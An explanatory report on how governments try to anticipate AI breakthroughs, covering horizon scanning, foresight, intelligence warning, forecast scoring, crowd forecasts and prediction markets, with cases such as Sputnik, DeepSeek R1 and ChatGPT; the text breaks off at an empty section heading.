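# How governments try to anticipate AI breakthroughs: horizon scanning with crowd forecasts, expert surveys, publication data and market data

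## What is anticipatory capability, and what counts as a technological surprise?

Anticipatory capability is a government's standing ability to notice, assess and prepare for developments before they take effect. Governments have long wanted it for weapons, epidemics and economic shocks. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a difficult case because private companies make many of the advances, the systems change within months, and one model can affect defence, employment and crime at once. Officials can employ staff to search for signs of change, pool forecasts from many people, survey researchers, count publications and patents, read market prices, or test AI models directly.

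The nearest official term to anticipatory capability is "anticipatory governance". *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery, 2022), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, applies the term to governments that use foresight throughout their work, from policy analysis to final decisions. That takes dedicated units, committees and laws, as well as a habit of thinking ahead among ordinary officials. Estonia has a Foresight Act, and its parliament has a Foresight Centre that compares its old scenarios with what happened. A government that never makes such checks may not know whether its anticipatory capability is any good, even if its foresight unit is busy.

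### Scanning, foresight, forecasting and warning

These four words name different jobs, though people often use them interchangeably. One case helps to separate them. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that upset a common assumption in Washington that China could not produce competitive AI at scale because US export controls cut it off from the most advanced chips. Suppose a US official in 2024 had wanted to see this coming.

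Horizon scanning is a systematic search of many sources for early signs of change that may matter later. The European Commission's definition, reproduced in Cuhls (2020), *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, includes trends, persistent problems, matters at the margins of current thinking, and weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a change that may or may not grow. Someone scanning in 2024 might have picked out Chinese papers on tailoring software to the quirks of weaker chips. Their job would have ended with reporting the find because, as Cuhls points out, scanning does not include debating findings or building strategy.

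Strategic foresight uses such finds to explore several possible futures, so that people can make better decisions now. Chip engineers, trade officials and China specialists might have worked through one future in which export controls held Chinese companies back, and another in which the controls pushed them to become more efficient. They would then have asked which policies worked in both. Cuhls insists that none of this is prediction.

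Forecasting means estimating the probability that a specific outcome will happen by a specific date. For example, a forecaster might give a 35% chance that a Chinese developer will release a model before the end of 2025 that scores within five points of the best American model on a named test.

Intelligence warning means reporting a danger to someone with the authority to act, while there is still time. *Strategic Warning*, Davis's paper from the CIA's school of analysis, describes work that draws on expert insight, specialised methods and every kind of source. For DeepSeek, this would have meant a memo warning the White House that a strong Chinese model was probably months away and would undercut the reasoning behind the export controls. A warning has to pass from collectors to analysts to policymakers, and *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* identifies several points along the way where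 errors can occur.

In the case of DeepSeek's R1, the failure seems to have been mostly in how evidence reached officials and how they interpreted it. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, report that R1 shocked the US policy community but not most AI researchers. Publications, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress as it happened, but officials rarely talked to the people who were following it. Officials also assumed that better hardware is always the answer. If this account is right, a better scan would not have helped much. But it is a one-page case study written after the event, and signals look clearer in hindsight.

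### Four ways to be surprised

A technological surprise is an advance whose arrival, speed or use a government did not expect and had not prepared for. Experts at the symposium behind the National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter* (2009) found that they had no standard definition, and used one from the US Defense Intelligence Agency that has four types of surprise. A government can be wrong about whether an advance happens, when it happens, who makes it, or what people use it for. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), on US Army research, keeps the same four types.

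Breakthroughs that nobody expected are rare. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite the discovery of prions in 1982 as an example. It challenged the belief that an infectious agent needs DNA or RNA, and eventually forced changes in food and blood safety. Such claims are hard to judge when they are first made. The claim of cold fusion, which would have been a far larger breakthrough, turned out to be wrong.

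A surprise of timing is an event that everyone expected eventually, but not when it happened. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, earlier than Americans had expected, partly because its spies had stolen secrets from Los Alamos.

A government may also know that a technology is possible but be wrong about who has it. At the end of the Cold War, the United States learned that the Soviet Union was still producing biological agents more than 21 years after it had promised to stop. DeepSeek was a surprise of the same kind.

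Another kind of surprise is a new use of familiar technology. The attackers of 11 September 2001 used airliners as weapons, and soldiers in Ukraine used hobby drones to spot targets for artillery and carry grenades. Neither use required a scientific discovery, so an office that read only scientific papers would have found little.

This leaves open who has to be surprised. Langan Riekhof and Lin call a development "strategic" only if it catches key decision makers unprepared, breaks core planning assumptions and requires a major response. They concede that the label is partly a matter of choice, since policymakers decide how strongly to respond.

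### Sputnik: what US officials already knew

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Much of the American public took it as proof that the United States had fallen behind, and journalists and members of Congress accused the CIA of an intelligence failure.

US intelligence agencies warned of a Soviet satellite before Sputnik, as Ryan and Keeley (2017) show in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's own journal. In December 1955 the agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgement for the country's leaders, that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. In March 1957 they issued another, concluding that the Soviets could do it that year. Richard Bissell of the CIA had argued in 1954 that the United States should go first, for the prestige, and a National Security Council paper made a similar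 point in May 1955. President Eisenhower's administration still chose the Navy's Vanguard programme over an Army proposal that promised a launch a year sooner, because he wanted good science and wanted to keep the satellite apart from the military missile programme.

Officials did not know when the Soviets would launch a satellite. New information in April 1957 pointed to a coming launch, but analysts could not tell whether it would be a satellite or a missile test. According to a later CIA summary, its analysts reported in June that a satellite launch was imminent, but documents from the time show less certainty. On 5 July the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, wrote that information on timing was "very sketchy" and that his analysts could not put a probability on when a launch might come. A CIA report of 30 September, four days before Sputnik launched, gave the impression that no launch was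 near.

Intelligence officers call knowledge that an event is coming *strategic warning* and knowledge of its date *tactical warning*. Eisenhower had strategic warning of a Soviet satellite, but it was incomplete. Ryan and Keeley quote a 1958 review in which the CIA admitted that its analysts had judged that the Soviets could orbit a satellite in 1957 but had never predicted that they would.

The CIA's journal has an interest in clearing the CIA, but the estimates are dated, which makes the record hard to dispute. The record also raises a problem for Langan Riekhof and Lin, who list Sputnik as a strategic surprise because the Soviet Union, supposedly backward, launched a satellite first. Their test requires a surprised decision maker, and the president was not surprised by the launch, though he had misjudged how everyone else would react. The US government created the Advanced Research Projects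 Agency in 1958 in response to a shock that its own analysts had anticipated.

### Three stages that forecasts confuse

Forecasts about AI often give a date without making clear what will happen on it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, separate three stages:

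- A capability exists once a system that has it runs anywhere, probably inside the company that built it.
- Deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include it.
- Societal change begins when the effects become measurable in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, even though they seem to disagree.

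The time between stages is uncertain. American factories had used electricity for two to four decades before productivity rose across whole sectors, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. A labour ministry can wait for evidence of the last stage because it will still have time to adjust, but a cyber defence agency needs to act sooner because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people have it.

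The earliest stage is the hardest for a state to see. The Soviet rocket programme needed a launch site, which American U-2 spy planes photographed. A new AI capability may leave no comparable trace. It sits on a company's servers, and the employees who test it are usually the first to notice it. Papers, patents and customers come later, if the company decides to publish or sell, and it may have legal or strategic reasons to wait. Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much computing power goes into a model, but this is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and companies keep many of the figures private.

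One example came on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5.3-Codex and described it as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The model had already done that work inside the company, and an official with no access there could have learned of it only from the announcement. Sarma and colleagues think that outsiders relying on indirect signs will do far worse than the laboratories' own monitoring, and that competition and fear of regulation discourage the laboratories from sharing what they find.

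Langan Riekhof and Lin are less worried because they think open innovation has made the mere emergence of a technology less likely to surprise anyone. This fits DeepSeek, since there was a public record of work in its field, but it fits work that a company keeps private much less well.

### Near-term monitoring and long-range assessment

Near-term monitoring, also called tactical monitoring, and long-range assessment, also called strategic assessment, differ in more than their time spans.

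| | Near-term monitoring | Long-range assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Time span | Days to about two years | About five years or more |
| Question | What can present systems do, what is going wrong, and where are the trends heading? | How may AI change the country's position? |
| Typical product | Incident alert, test report on a new model, monthly trend brief | Scenario study, comparison with rival states, estimate to guide defence or industrial plans |

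The names are easily confused with strategic and tactical warning, which concern whether an analyst knows the date of an event. The two estimates on Sputnik gave strategic warning over a span of less than three years.

Near-term and long-term assessment compete for the same experts. At the 2009 National Academies symposium, military commands cared mostly about the near term, and some dismissed 20-year assessments as too uncertain to be useful. Producers of scientific intelligence replied that the armed forces take about 20 years to buy a major new system, while most intelligence work covered only the next five. Participants generally agreed that neglecting the period from five to ten years ahead left the country very vulnerable to surprise. These opinions were not backed by figures on staff or budgets, but a pull towards urgent work seems plausible.

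### How to score a probability

The CIA's statement that the Soviets could orbit a satellite in 1957 was almost impossible to disprove, because even if they had not launched one that year, the analysts could have maintained that the Soviets had the ability. A scorable forecast needs a probability, a deadline and resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened.

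The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. The score for one forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all their forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

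Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards honesty. If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who answers 80% can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Rounding up to 100% or hedging down to 60% worsens the expected score to 0.20. In general, if the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*.

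Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Here is an invented forecaster with 100 settled forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Actual share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% | Calibrated |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% | Calibrated |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% | Too confident |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | Too confident |

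Her Brier score is 0.178. If she had forecast 60% and 70% in the last two rows, she would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.168. Of the 100 events, 36 happened, so a colleague who forecast 36% every time would also be perfectly calibrated, but he would score a worse 0.230 because he did not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

It is hard to judge calibration on the largest questions about AI because doing so requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI.

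### Misses and false alarms

Someone has to choose how high a forecast probability must be before the government raises an alarm. At any threshold, the government will make two kinds of error: misses, when an event happens without an alarm, and false alarms, when it raises an alarm and no event follows.

The forecaster in the table illustrates the trade-off between missed events and false alarms. If her government raises the alarm whenever her forecast is 70% or higher, it raises 40 alarms, 14 of them false, and misses 10 of the 36 events. If it lowers the threshold to 30%, it misses only 4 events, but false alarms double to 28. A better forecaster could reduce both errors, while changing the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

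The probability at which a government should raise an alarm depends on the losses from false alarms and misses. If a false alarm causes a loss of *C*, a miss causes a loss of *M*, and a timely alarm would prevent the loss from a miss, then raising the alarm reduces the expected loss whenever the probability exceeds *C* / (*C* + *M*). When a miss causes four times the loss of a false alarm, that threshold is 20%. Governments can seldom estimate these losses confidently, but the formula explains why it can be sensible to prepare for something that will probably not happen.

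American intelligence made both errors within about a year. Before 11 September 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept foreign intelligence agencies and domestic police from sharing what they knew in time, and they missed the attacks. In 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The analysts had reasons to believe this, because Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before, practised deception and obstructed inspectors. After the invasion, US forces found no evidence of the programmes. False alarms also do harm that the formula leaves out, because officials who have heard too many of them stop listening. Grabo lists this "Cry-Wolf Syndrome" among the hazards of the work in *Warning Intelligence*.

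## How does a government scanning unit find and sort early signals?

Like any forecaster, a government scanning unit has to trade off misses against false alarms, but its task is much harder because very few of the things its staff read about will ever matter. A full scan has six steps. The unit sets a scope, collects signals, discards most of them, interprets the rest as a group, rates how likely and how serious each one is, and hands the result to a policy owner, an official who is responsible for the subject and can act on it.

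### Setting the scope

A scan can start from a social problem or from a technology. CRDS (2024), the research-strategy centre of the Japan Science and Technology Agency, sees a drawback in each approach. A team that starts from a problem can weigh technology against other remedies, but it may miss the beginnings of a game-changing technology because it isn't looking for them. A team that starts from technology can find those beginnings and trace a path from the laboratory to everyday use, but it sees everything through technology and can miss other important points of view.

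OpenAI announced GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in 2020. An education ministry scanning for threats to exams in 2021 might have looked at essay-writing services and smartphones and missed GPT-3. A science ministry scanning computer science would probably have found it, but might have filed it under research and had no reason to tell the people who ran exams.

### Collecting signals

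Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, a unit in the Prime Minister's Office, treats a signal as recent news that gives a clue to a larger change. *Honing Our Edge* (Tse, 2026) mentions two signals that the staff have discussed: human brain cells running data centres in Singapore, and US states banning cloud seeding because of conspiracy theories about it.

Scanning units draw on different sources. The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), through which the EU's institutions study long-term trends together, has scanners in those institutions and in international organisations. They post "signs of new" on a shared platform for discussion, according to *ESPAS Horizon Scanning*, a page on the European Commission's Knowledge4Policy website. The UK's Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, does desk research, gathers information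 from other departments and talks to experts in universities and companies, as it explains in techUK's *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025). Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) also searches parliamentary minutes and the themes of research grants.

All of these sources can be late. A subject appears in parliamentary minutes or grant titles only after somebody has noticed it, and experts can share only what they know and are free to discuss.

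### Filtering, and why most flagged signals are false

Suppose a unit collects 1,000 signals in a year, 10 of which will turn out to matter. Its filter, which could be a panel of experts or software, catches 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990.

| | Signals that matter | Signals that do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | about 50 | about 58 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 940 | about 942 |
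| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The filter classifies about 95% of signals correctly, but only about 14% of the signals it flags matter, because unimportant signals are so much more common. If a share *b* of all signals matter, and the filter flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then the share of flagged signals that matter is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Here that is 0.008 / 0.0575, or about 14%.

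If an analyst needs a day to check each flagged signal, the unit spends 58 days on checks, about 50 of them on false alarms. Checking everything would take far longer, at 1,000 days. The larger danger is to the unit's credibility. If it sent all 58 signals to a minister unchecked, about six in seven would be false alarms. The minister would have nearly an even chance of finding nothing that mattered in the first five, and might stop reading there.

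Catching more of the important signals would do little for that credibility. A filter that caught all 10 would raise the share of flagged signals that are real only from 14% to 17%. One that still caught 8 but wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would raise it to 45%. The unit could also require signals to pass a second panel. If that panel were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about nine signals would pass both, and 72% of them would be real, but the unit would lose nearly four of the ten important signals. Colleagues also tend to share blind spots, so a second panel would probably help less than these figures suggest.

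These figures are invented. A real unit would struggle to measure its own, because it would have to follow up the signals it discarded to learn how many important ones it had missed.

NISTEP relies mostly on people to filter signals. For its eleventh foresight survey, it gathered 233 signals from its routine scanning, 54 articles from its own journal, the 923 topics of the previous survey, 895 active research areas and suggestions from learned societies. A committee of 11 and seven specialist panels, with 74 members between them, used this material to write and select 702 topics. Panels that each cover one field know it well but may be poor at spotting developments that fall between fields.

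### Interpreting signals in a group

ESPAS holds monthly workshops in which participants look for links between signs from different sectors and imagine what might come of them. The whole team at Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, including interns, spends an hour on this every Monday.

Cuhls warns that horizon scanning often leaves out interpretation. She says it has recently become an automated exercise that only gathers information about new science and technology. Unlike Cuhls, ESPAS and the Singapore centre treat interpretation as part of scanning, probably because a list of unusual facts alone is of little use to a minister.

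Some groups use more formal methods. *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), recommends several, including the futures wheel and cross-impact analysis. To make a futures wheel, a group writes a development in the middle of a page, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and their consequences in an outer ring. If the development is "software writes passable essays", the inner ring might include "students hand in essays they did not write" and the outer ring "exam boards drop coursework". In a cross-impact analysis, the group considers pairs of developments and asks whether one would make the other more or less likely.

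None of this helps much if all the participants start from the same assumption. For example, US officials at a 2024 workshop who all trusted in better hardware could have read China's work on weaker chips as a sign of desperation.

Bringing in people from other agencies may help. Singapore launched its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme in 2004, after a review of national security. RSIS (2020), a school of international studies in Singapore, quotes then deputy prime minister Tony Tan, who hoped the programme would help the country "anticipate and deal with shocks to our system". Civil Service College's *Thinking About the Future* says the programme's software was meant to help analysts pick up weak signals, and that it gave analysts from different agencies a shared place to compare views and build models. These accounts describe the programme's purpose and come mostly from the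 government that built it. They do not report how many shocks it detected.

### Rating likelihood and impact

After some of its monthly workshops, ESPAS holds another in which participants pick the three of about 20 signals that could have the most impact. One reason to rank by impact alone is that there are seldom enough similar cases to estimate how likely a weak signal is to grow. But this favours a far-fetched idea with enormous consequences over a probable one with moderate consequences.

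Another common method is to score each signal's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. An almost certain nuisance (5 × 1) then ties with an improbable catastrophe (1 × 5), though a government would want to budget for the first and make emergency plans for the second. Nobody can check the scores afterwards, because no outcome can show that a likelihood of 2 should have been a 3. A probability with a deadline and resolution criteria avoids this problem but takes longer to write.

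NISTEP puts its 702 topics to a wider group of experts in a Delphi survey, a repeated questionnaire in which respondents can revise their answers after seeing what others said. This gives more considered ratings, but it is slow. *第12回科学技術予測調査* (Kurogi, 2025), a paper on the twelfth survey, explains that NISTEP has run its foresight survey about every five years since 1971. That schedule suits the national science plan, which the survey is meant to inform, much better than it suits AI.

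### Handing the result to a policy owner

A good signal can still go unread. *Models of Horizon Scanning* (2015), from the German institute Fraunhofer ISI, advised the EU's institutions to fit scanning results to users' needs and limited attention, and to send each result to the right people. ESPAS publishes a newsletter three times a year. Each issue covers around 20 signals but gives most of its space to three. A signal that just misses one issue may wait four months for the next, although the scanners can discuss it in the meantime.

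Singapore delivers scenario planning when ministries have to make decisions anyway. *Whole-of government integrated risk management in Singapore* (Ng, 2013) describes it as part of the government's yearly strategy and budget cycles. Even so, the country's Civil Service College has asked why decision makers with plenty of information fail to respond to signs of an imminent crisis.

It is hard to know how much these arrangements achieve. The UK's Government Office for Science acknowledges that there is little evidence on the impact of foresight work, and that most available case studies cover single projects or units rather than whole governments.

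### The UK's scanners and ChatGPT

The Government Office for Science follows up some signals with a rapid technology assessment, a short introduction to a technology for policymakers. According to its *Building a shared understanding of emerging technologies* (2023), the office chooses topics from its own scanning and from what other departments want to know about. Its staff combine experts' views with their own analysis of global research and investment, and the experts then review the draft. Each assessment covers what the technology is, how people could use it, what it offers the UK, and how the UK compares with other countries. The office also runs foresight studies that look 20 to 80 years ahead.

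The Government Office for Science completed its assessment of AI in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published *Summary Report Artificial Intelligence* in March. The report sensibly pointed out that many products could come to depend on a few large models and inherit their defects, and that high costs could leave control of those models with a small number of organisations. But it came too late to give early warning of ChatGPT, which it listed among models that had already "received widespread attention".

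In its 2025 article for techUK, the office says that ChatGPT's release can reasonably count as a technology surprise. The science behind it was not secret, since GPT-3 had been public for more than two years and appears in the assessment as an example. Governments seem to have been caught out by how quickly people started using it. The office says that rapid adoption of an existing technology is one kind of surprise it looks for. Its scanners may have flagged language models before 2022 without anyone acting, in which case the fault lay in the hand-over.

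After ChatGPT, the office described the signals about AI and robots as "numerous and clear". It consulted more than 40 experts to separate hype from sound engineering. They expected AI to make robots much more adaptable and easier to set up, but said that developers still needed more data and models made specifically for robots. By this stage the office was helping departments judge a strong signal rather than looking for weak ones, which may be the more useful service when a technology is already in the news.

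In late 2026, the UK government was still describing the pace of AI progress as a surprise. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was due to say on 30 November that the most advanced models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". This is a politician's phrase, and some forecasters did expect fast progress, but it suggests that the government had not adopted their expectations.

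### What 129 scans have in common

Other governments run scans like these. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, ranging from the work of single government units to international projects. Researchers at Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans* project contributed to it by collecting 64 recent, publicly available scans and helping to classify the organisations that produce them. The OECD picks out technologies such as advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering.

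Agreement between scans is weaker evidence than it looks, because scanners read each other's work. NISTEP's panels, for instance, used material from similar organisations in Japan and abroad. If ten units name quantum computing, they may not have reached that judgement independently. Officials also hardly need a scan to learn about a technology that is already on every list.

The OECD also reports that early signals are hard to interpret, and calls for robust standards and more cooperation between countries. Common standards would make it easier to compare different units' results, but they could also make the scans more alike, and the units might then all miss the same signals.

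### Using AI to scan

The Government Office for Science has used language-processing software to read large amounts of text and flag key phrases, which its human scanners then investigate. Its *Automating Horizon Scanning using Artificial intelligence (AI)* explains that the software is used because spotting new technologies by other means takes a lot of staff time. Text mining of scientific papers is a more developed version of the same idea.

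In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries and found that two-thirds already used AI in their work. Of those users, 60% applied it to horizon scanning and 69% to analysing or grouping trends, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). The benefits they mentioned most often were saving time (39%) and processing large amounts of data (17%). Most users saved a modest amount of time. The largest group, who used AI only for simple research tasks, reported working about 10–15% faster.

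Their most frequent complaint was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal (30%). Some also said they could not trace an answer to its source and had to spend time checking it, or that the tools relied too heavily on English-language, Western and historical material. Government staff had additional problems, such as rules against putting confidential documents into the tools. Only 53% of public-sector respondents thought they had the right skills, compared with 93% in the private sector.

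Respondents complained that AI tools rely on existing knowledge and struggle to pick out improbable signals and possible disruptions, which are central to scanning. If they are right, the tools will be best at finding things that many people have already written about. The survey can't confirm this, because it collected opinions from members of foresight networks and did not test whether scans with AI found more of what later mattered.

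There is a little evidence from a related task. The UK's science department, DSIT, published a comparison of two reviews of research on technology and economic growth, one done with AI and one without. According to a summary by APO, an online policy library, the AI-assisted review took 23% less time, but its text was less fluent and needed more revision. This was a single comparison, and reviewing known research is easier than looking for things that few people have noticed.

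Time saved on reading can also be lost to checking more flagged signals. Suppose AI tools let the unit in the earlier example collect 2,000 signals instead of 1,000, but only 2 of the extra 1,000 matter. With the same filter, the unit now flags about 109 signals, of which fewer than 10 matter (9%). Even if the tools cut the time for each check by 15%, the checks would take about 93 days instead of 58, and the unit would catch one or two more signals that matter. The extra time could be worth it if one of them pointed to a breakthrough as important as ChatGPT.

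## How are crowd forecasts made, and how accurate are they?

A crowd forecast is a single probability that organisers make by combining the separate estimates of many people. Governments can check this number, unlike the 1-to-5 ratings that scanning units often give to signals. In an early example of combining estimates, the statistician Francis Galton collected guesses at an ox's weight from people at a country fair in 1906, and the median guess was almost exactly right. The story appears in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting*, published by ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that once ran a forecasting site for the US government.

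### From a question to a score

Before anyone makes a forecast, the organisers have to write resolution criteria. For the earlier question of whether a Chinese developer will release a model by the end of 2025 that scores within five points of the best American one, they must decide whether an announcement counts as a release, whose test results they will accept, and what to do if the test changes during the year. Otherwise, a company might claim a gap of four points while independent testers measure eight, and forecasters who understood Chinese AI well could still receive a worse accuracy score.

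Many policy questions, such as whether US export controls are working, are too broad to settle in this way. ARLIS suggests breaking such a question into the factors that would decide it, and then into measurable signs of each factor. One factor for export controls is whether China can build its own chipmaking machines. The research institute RAND asked its crowd about China's ability to produce advanced lithography tools, which print circuits onto chips. It was comparing the crowd's answers with forecasts from its own analysts (RAND, 2024).

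Each forecaster then gives a probability, usually with a written reason. ARLIS recommends keeping participants anonymous to each other, which makes it easier for a junior analyst to contradict a senior one. People who see the group's current figure before answering may move their own estimates towards it, so their answers add less information.

Forecasters can change their estimates whenever they like, and the platform recalculates the combined forecast each time. Many platforms score people for every day a question is open and average the results. Suppose a question runs for 100 days and the event happens. Someone who forecast 30% for 60 days and 80% for the other 40 gets a Brier score of 0.31. Someone who forecast 80% from the start gets 0.04. Daily scoring rewards people for being right early, when a government still has time to use the forecast.

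### Combining the estimates

If five people put the chance of a competitive Chinese model at 10%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 70%, the median, or middle estimate, is 20%. The mean is 30% because the 70% estimate pulls it up. Raising that estimate to 95% would increase the mean to 35% but leave the median at 20%. Using the median keeps eccentric forecasters and typing errors from distorting the forecast, but it also limits the influence of an outlier who may know more, for example from reading Chinese research papers. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, uses the median for yes-or-no questions and gives recent estimates more weight.

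There is a mathematical reason to average. Whatever happens,

Brier score of the mean = average Brier score of the members − variance of their estimates.

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean, which here is 0.044. If the Chinese model appears, the five people score 0.534 on average and the mean forecast scores 0.49. If it does not appear, they score 0.134 on average and the mean forecast scores 0.09. The mean always beats the average member when the estimates differ, though it may still lose to the best member. The median can do worse than the average member. In this example, it scores 0.64 if the model appears.

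Organisers can also give more weight to people with records of accurate forecasts. If the person at 70% is counted three times, the mean rises to 41%. Weighting forecasters this way requires a history of settled questions, so a new platform can't do it well.

### Pushing a forecast away from 50%

Combined forecasts are often too cautious. Organisers can correct for this by replacing the pooled estimate *p* with

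*pᵃ* / (*pᵃ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵃ*),

where *a* is greater than 1. With *p* = 0.7 and *a* = 2, the result is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

The correction makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence. For example, two analysts might both start at 50% and move to 70%, one after hearing something from a chip engineer and the other after hearing something unrelated from a customs official. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so a person who knew both would put the odds at 49 to 9, or 84%. Averaging the two forecasts gives only 70%. But if both analysts had moved to 70% after reading the same newspaper article, 70% would be right and the correction would make the forecast overconfident.

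Real crowds fall somewhere in between, so organisers should choose *a* by testing it on similar questions that have already been settled. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of studies by Metaculus and others, reports that a closely related correction improved the Brier scores of AI forecasters by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The gain is small, but the correction takes almost no extra work.

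The formula can be badly wrong for rare events such as breakthroughs, because it treats 50% as the starting point. If the two analysts had started at 5% and separate evidence had moved each of them to 20%, a person who knew both pieces of evidence would be at about 54%. The formula, with *a* = 2, instead lowers 20% to 6%. A government that issues warnings at 20% would therefore not issue one, even though the event was more likely than not to happen.

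### Polls and prediction markets

The forecasts described so far come from probability polls, in which people state their estimates. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. A trader who believes the chance is 50% expects to gain 15 cents by buying a contract for 35 cents. Such purchases raise the price until no one expects to profit by buying more, so officials can read the price as a rough probability.

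A prediction market rewards people for correcting a mistake as soon as they notice it and lets them stake more when they are more confident. A poll's forecasts can become outdated because its members have less reason to update them. But a market needs many traders. If only three people are trading on the output of Chinese chip factories, one with a large budget could move the price from 30 to 60 cents, and there might be nobody to move it back.

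Questions that take years to resolve cause another problem because they tie up traders' money. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 40% chance of happening within five years, and that savings earn 4% a year. A contract that pays $1 at the end of the five years if the event happens is then worth about 33 cents today. The opposite contract is worth about 49 cents and costs $1 minus the price of the first, so betting against the event is worthwhile only if the first contract costs more than about 51 cents. Nobody has a reason to trade while the price is between 33 and 51 cents, even though everyone believes the chance is 40%. An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' stakes. Without interest, a market price for an AI breakthrough in the 2030s is a poor guide to what traders believe.

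### The IARPA tournament

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament between university-led teams. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports that the project recruited more than 20,000 volunteers and that IARPA asked nearly 500 questions about world affairs. Most forecasts covered events between one month and one year ahead.

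IARPA compared each team's forecasts with the combined forecasts of a control group. According to Tetlock and Gardner, the Good Judgment Project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. These figures come from one of the project's leaders, Tetlock, but IARPA set the questions and ran the contest.

The project also tested what improved accuracy by randomly assigning volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. About an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and people in teams did better than people working alone. ARLIS estimates that better ways of combining forecasts improve accuracy by up to 30%.

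The project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters in teams and called them superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That would give a government about eight more months of warning at the same reliability.

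*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) used the tournament to compare polls with markets. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one or the other and followed 261 questions. The market was more accurate than the simple mean of the poll. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent estimates and to people with good records, then moved the combined forecast further from 50%. The polls' advantage was largest early in long questions, which is useful to governments that want early warning.

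It's less clear what the tournament shows about forecasting AI breakthroughs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* points out that IARPA chose questions that were easy to write and settle, which made them less useful to policymakers. Accuracy on questions that last a few months is also weak evidence of accuracy on forecasts ten years ahead.

### A prediction market against analysts' reports

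US intelligence agencies also ran a prediction market for their own staff. *Comparative Evaluation of the Forecast Accuracy of Analysis Reports and a Prediction Market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market's prices with intelligence reports on the same questions. Most reports used words instead of probabilities, so five analysts who had not worked on the reports read them and estimated the probability each one implied. By this measure, the market was more accurate than the reports.

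Mandel (2019) disputed this in a commentary. The five analysts had recorded their own forecasts before reading the reports, and the probabilities they attributed to the reports closely followed those forecasts. The study may therefore have measured the analysts' opinions as much as the reports. Mandel also found that the analysts' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, and slightly more accurate after they had read the reports. This casts doubt on the idea that the market won because it drew on a crowd, and suggests that the reports contained useful information.

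Mandel's objection seems strong enough to leave the result open. A new study could easily avoid the problem if analysts wrote a probability beside each judgement in their reports. Researchers could then score the reports directly, without relying on readers to interpret them.

### Cosmic Bazaar and INFER

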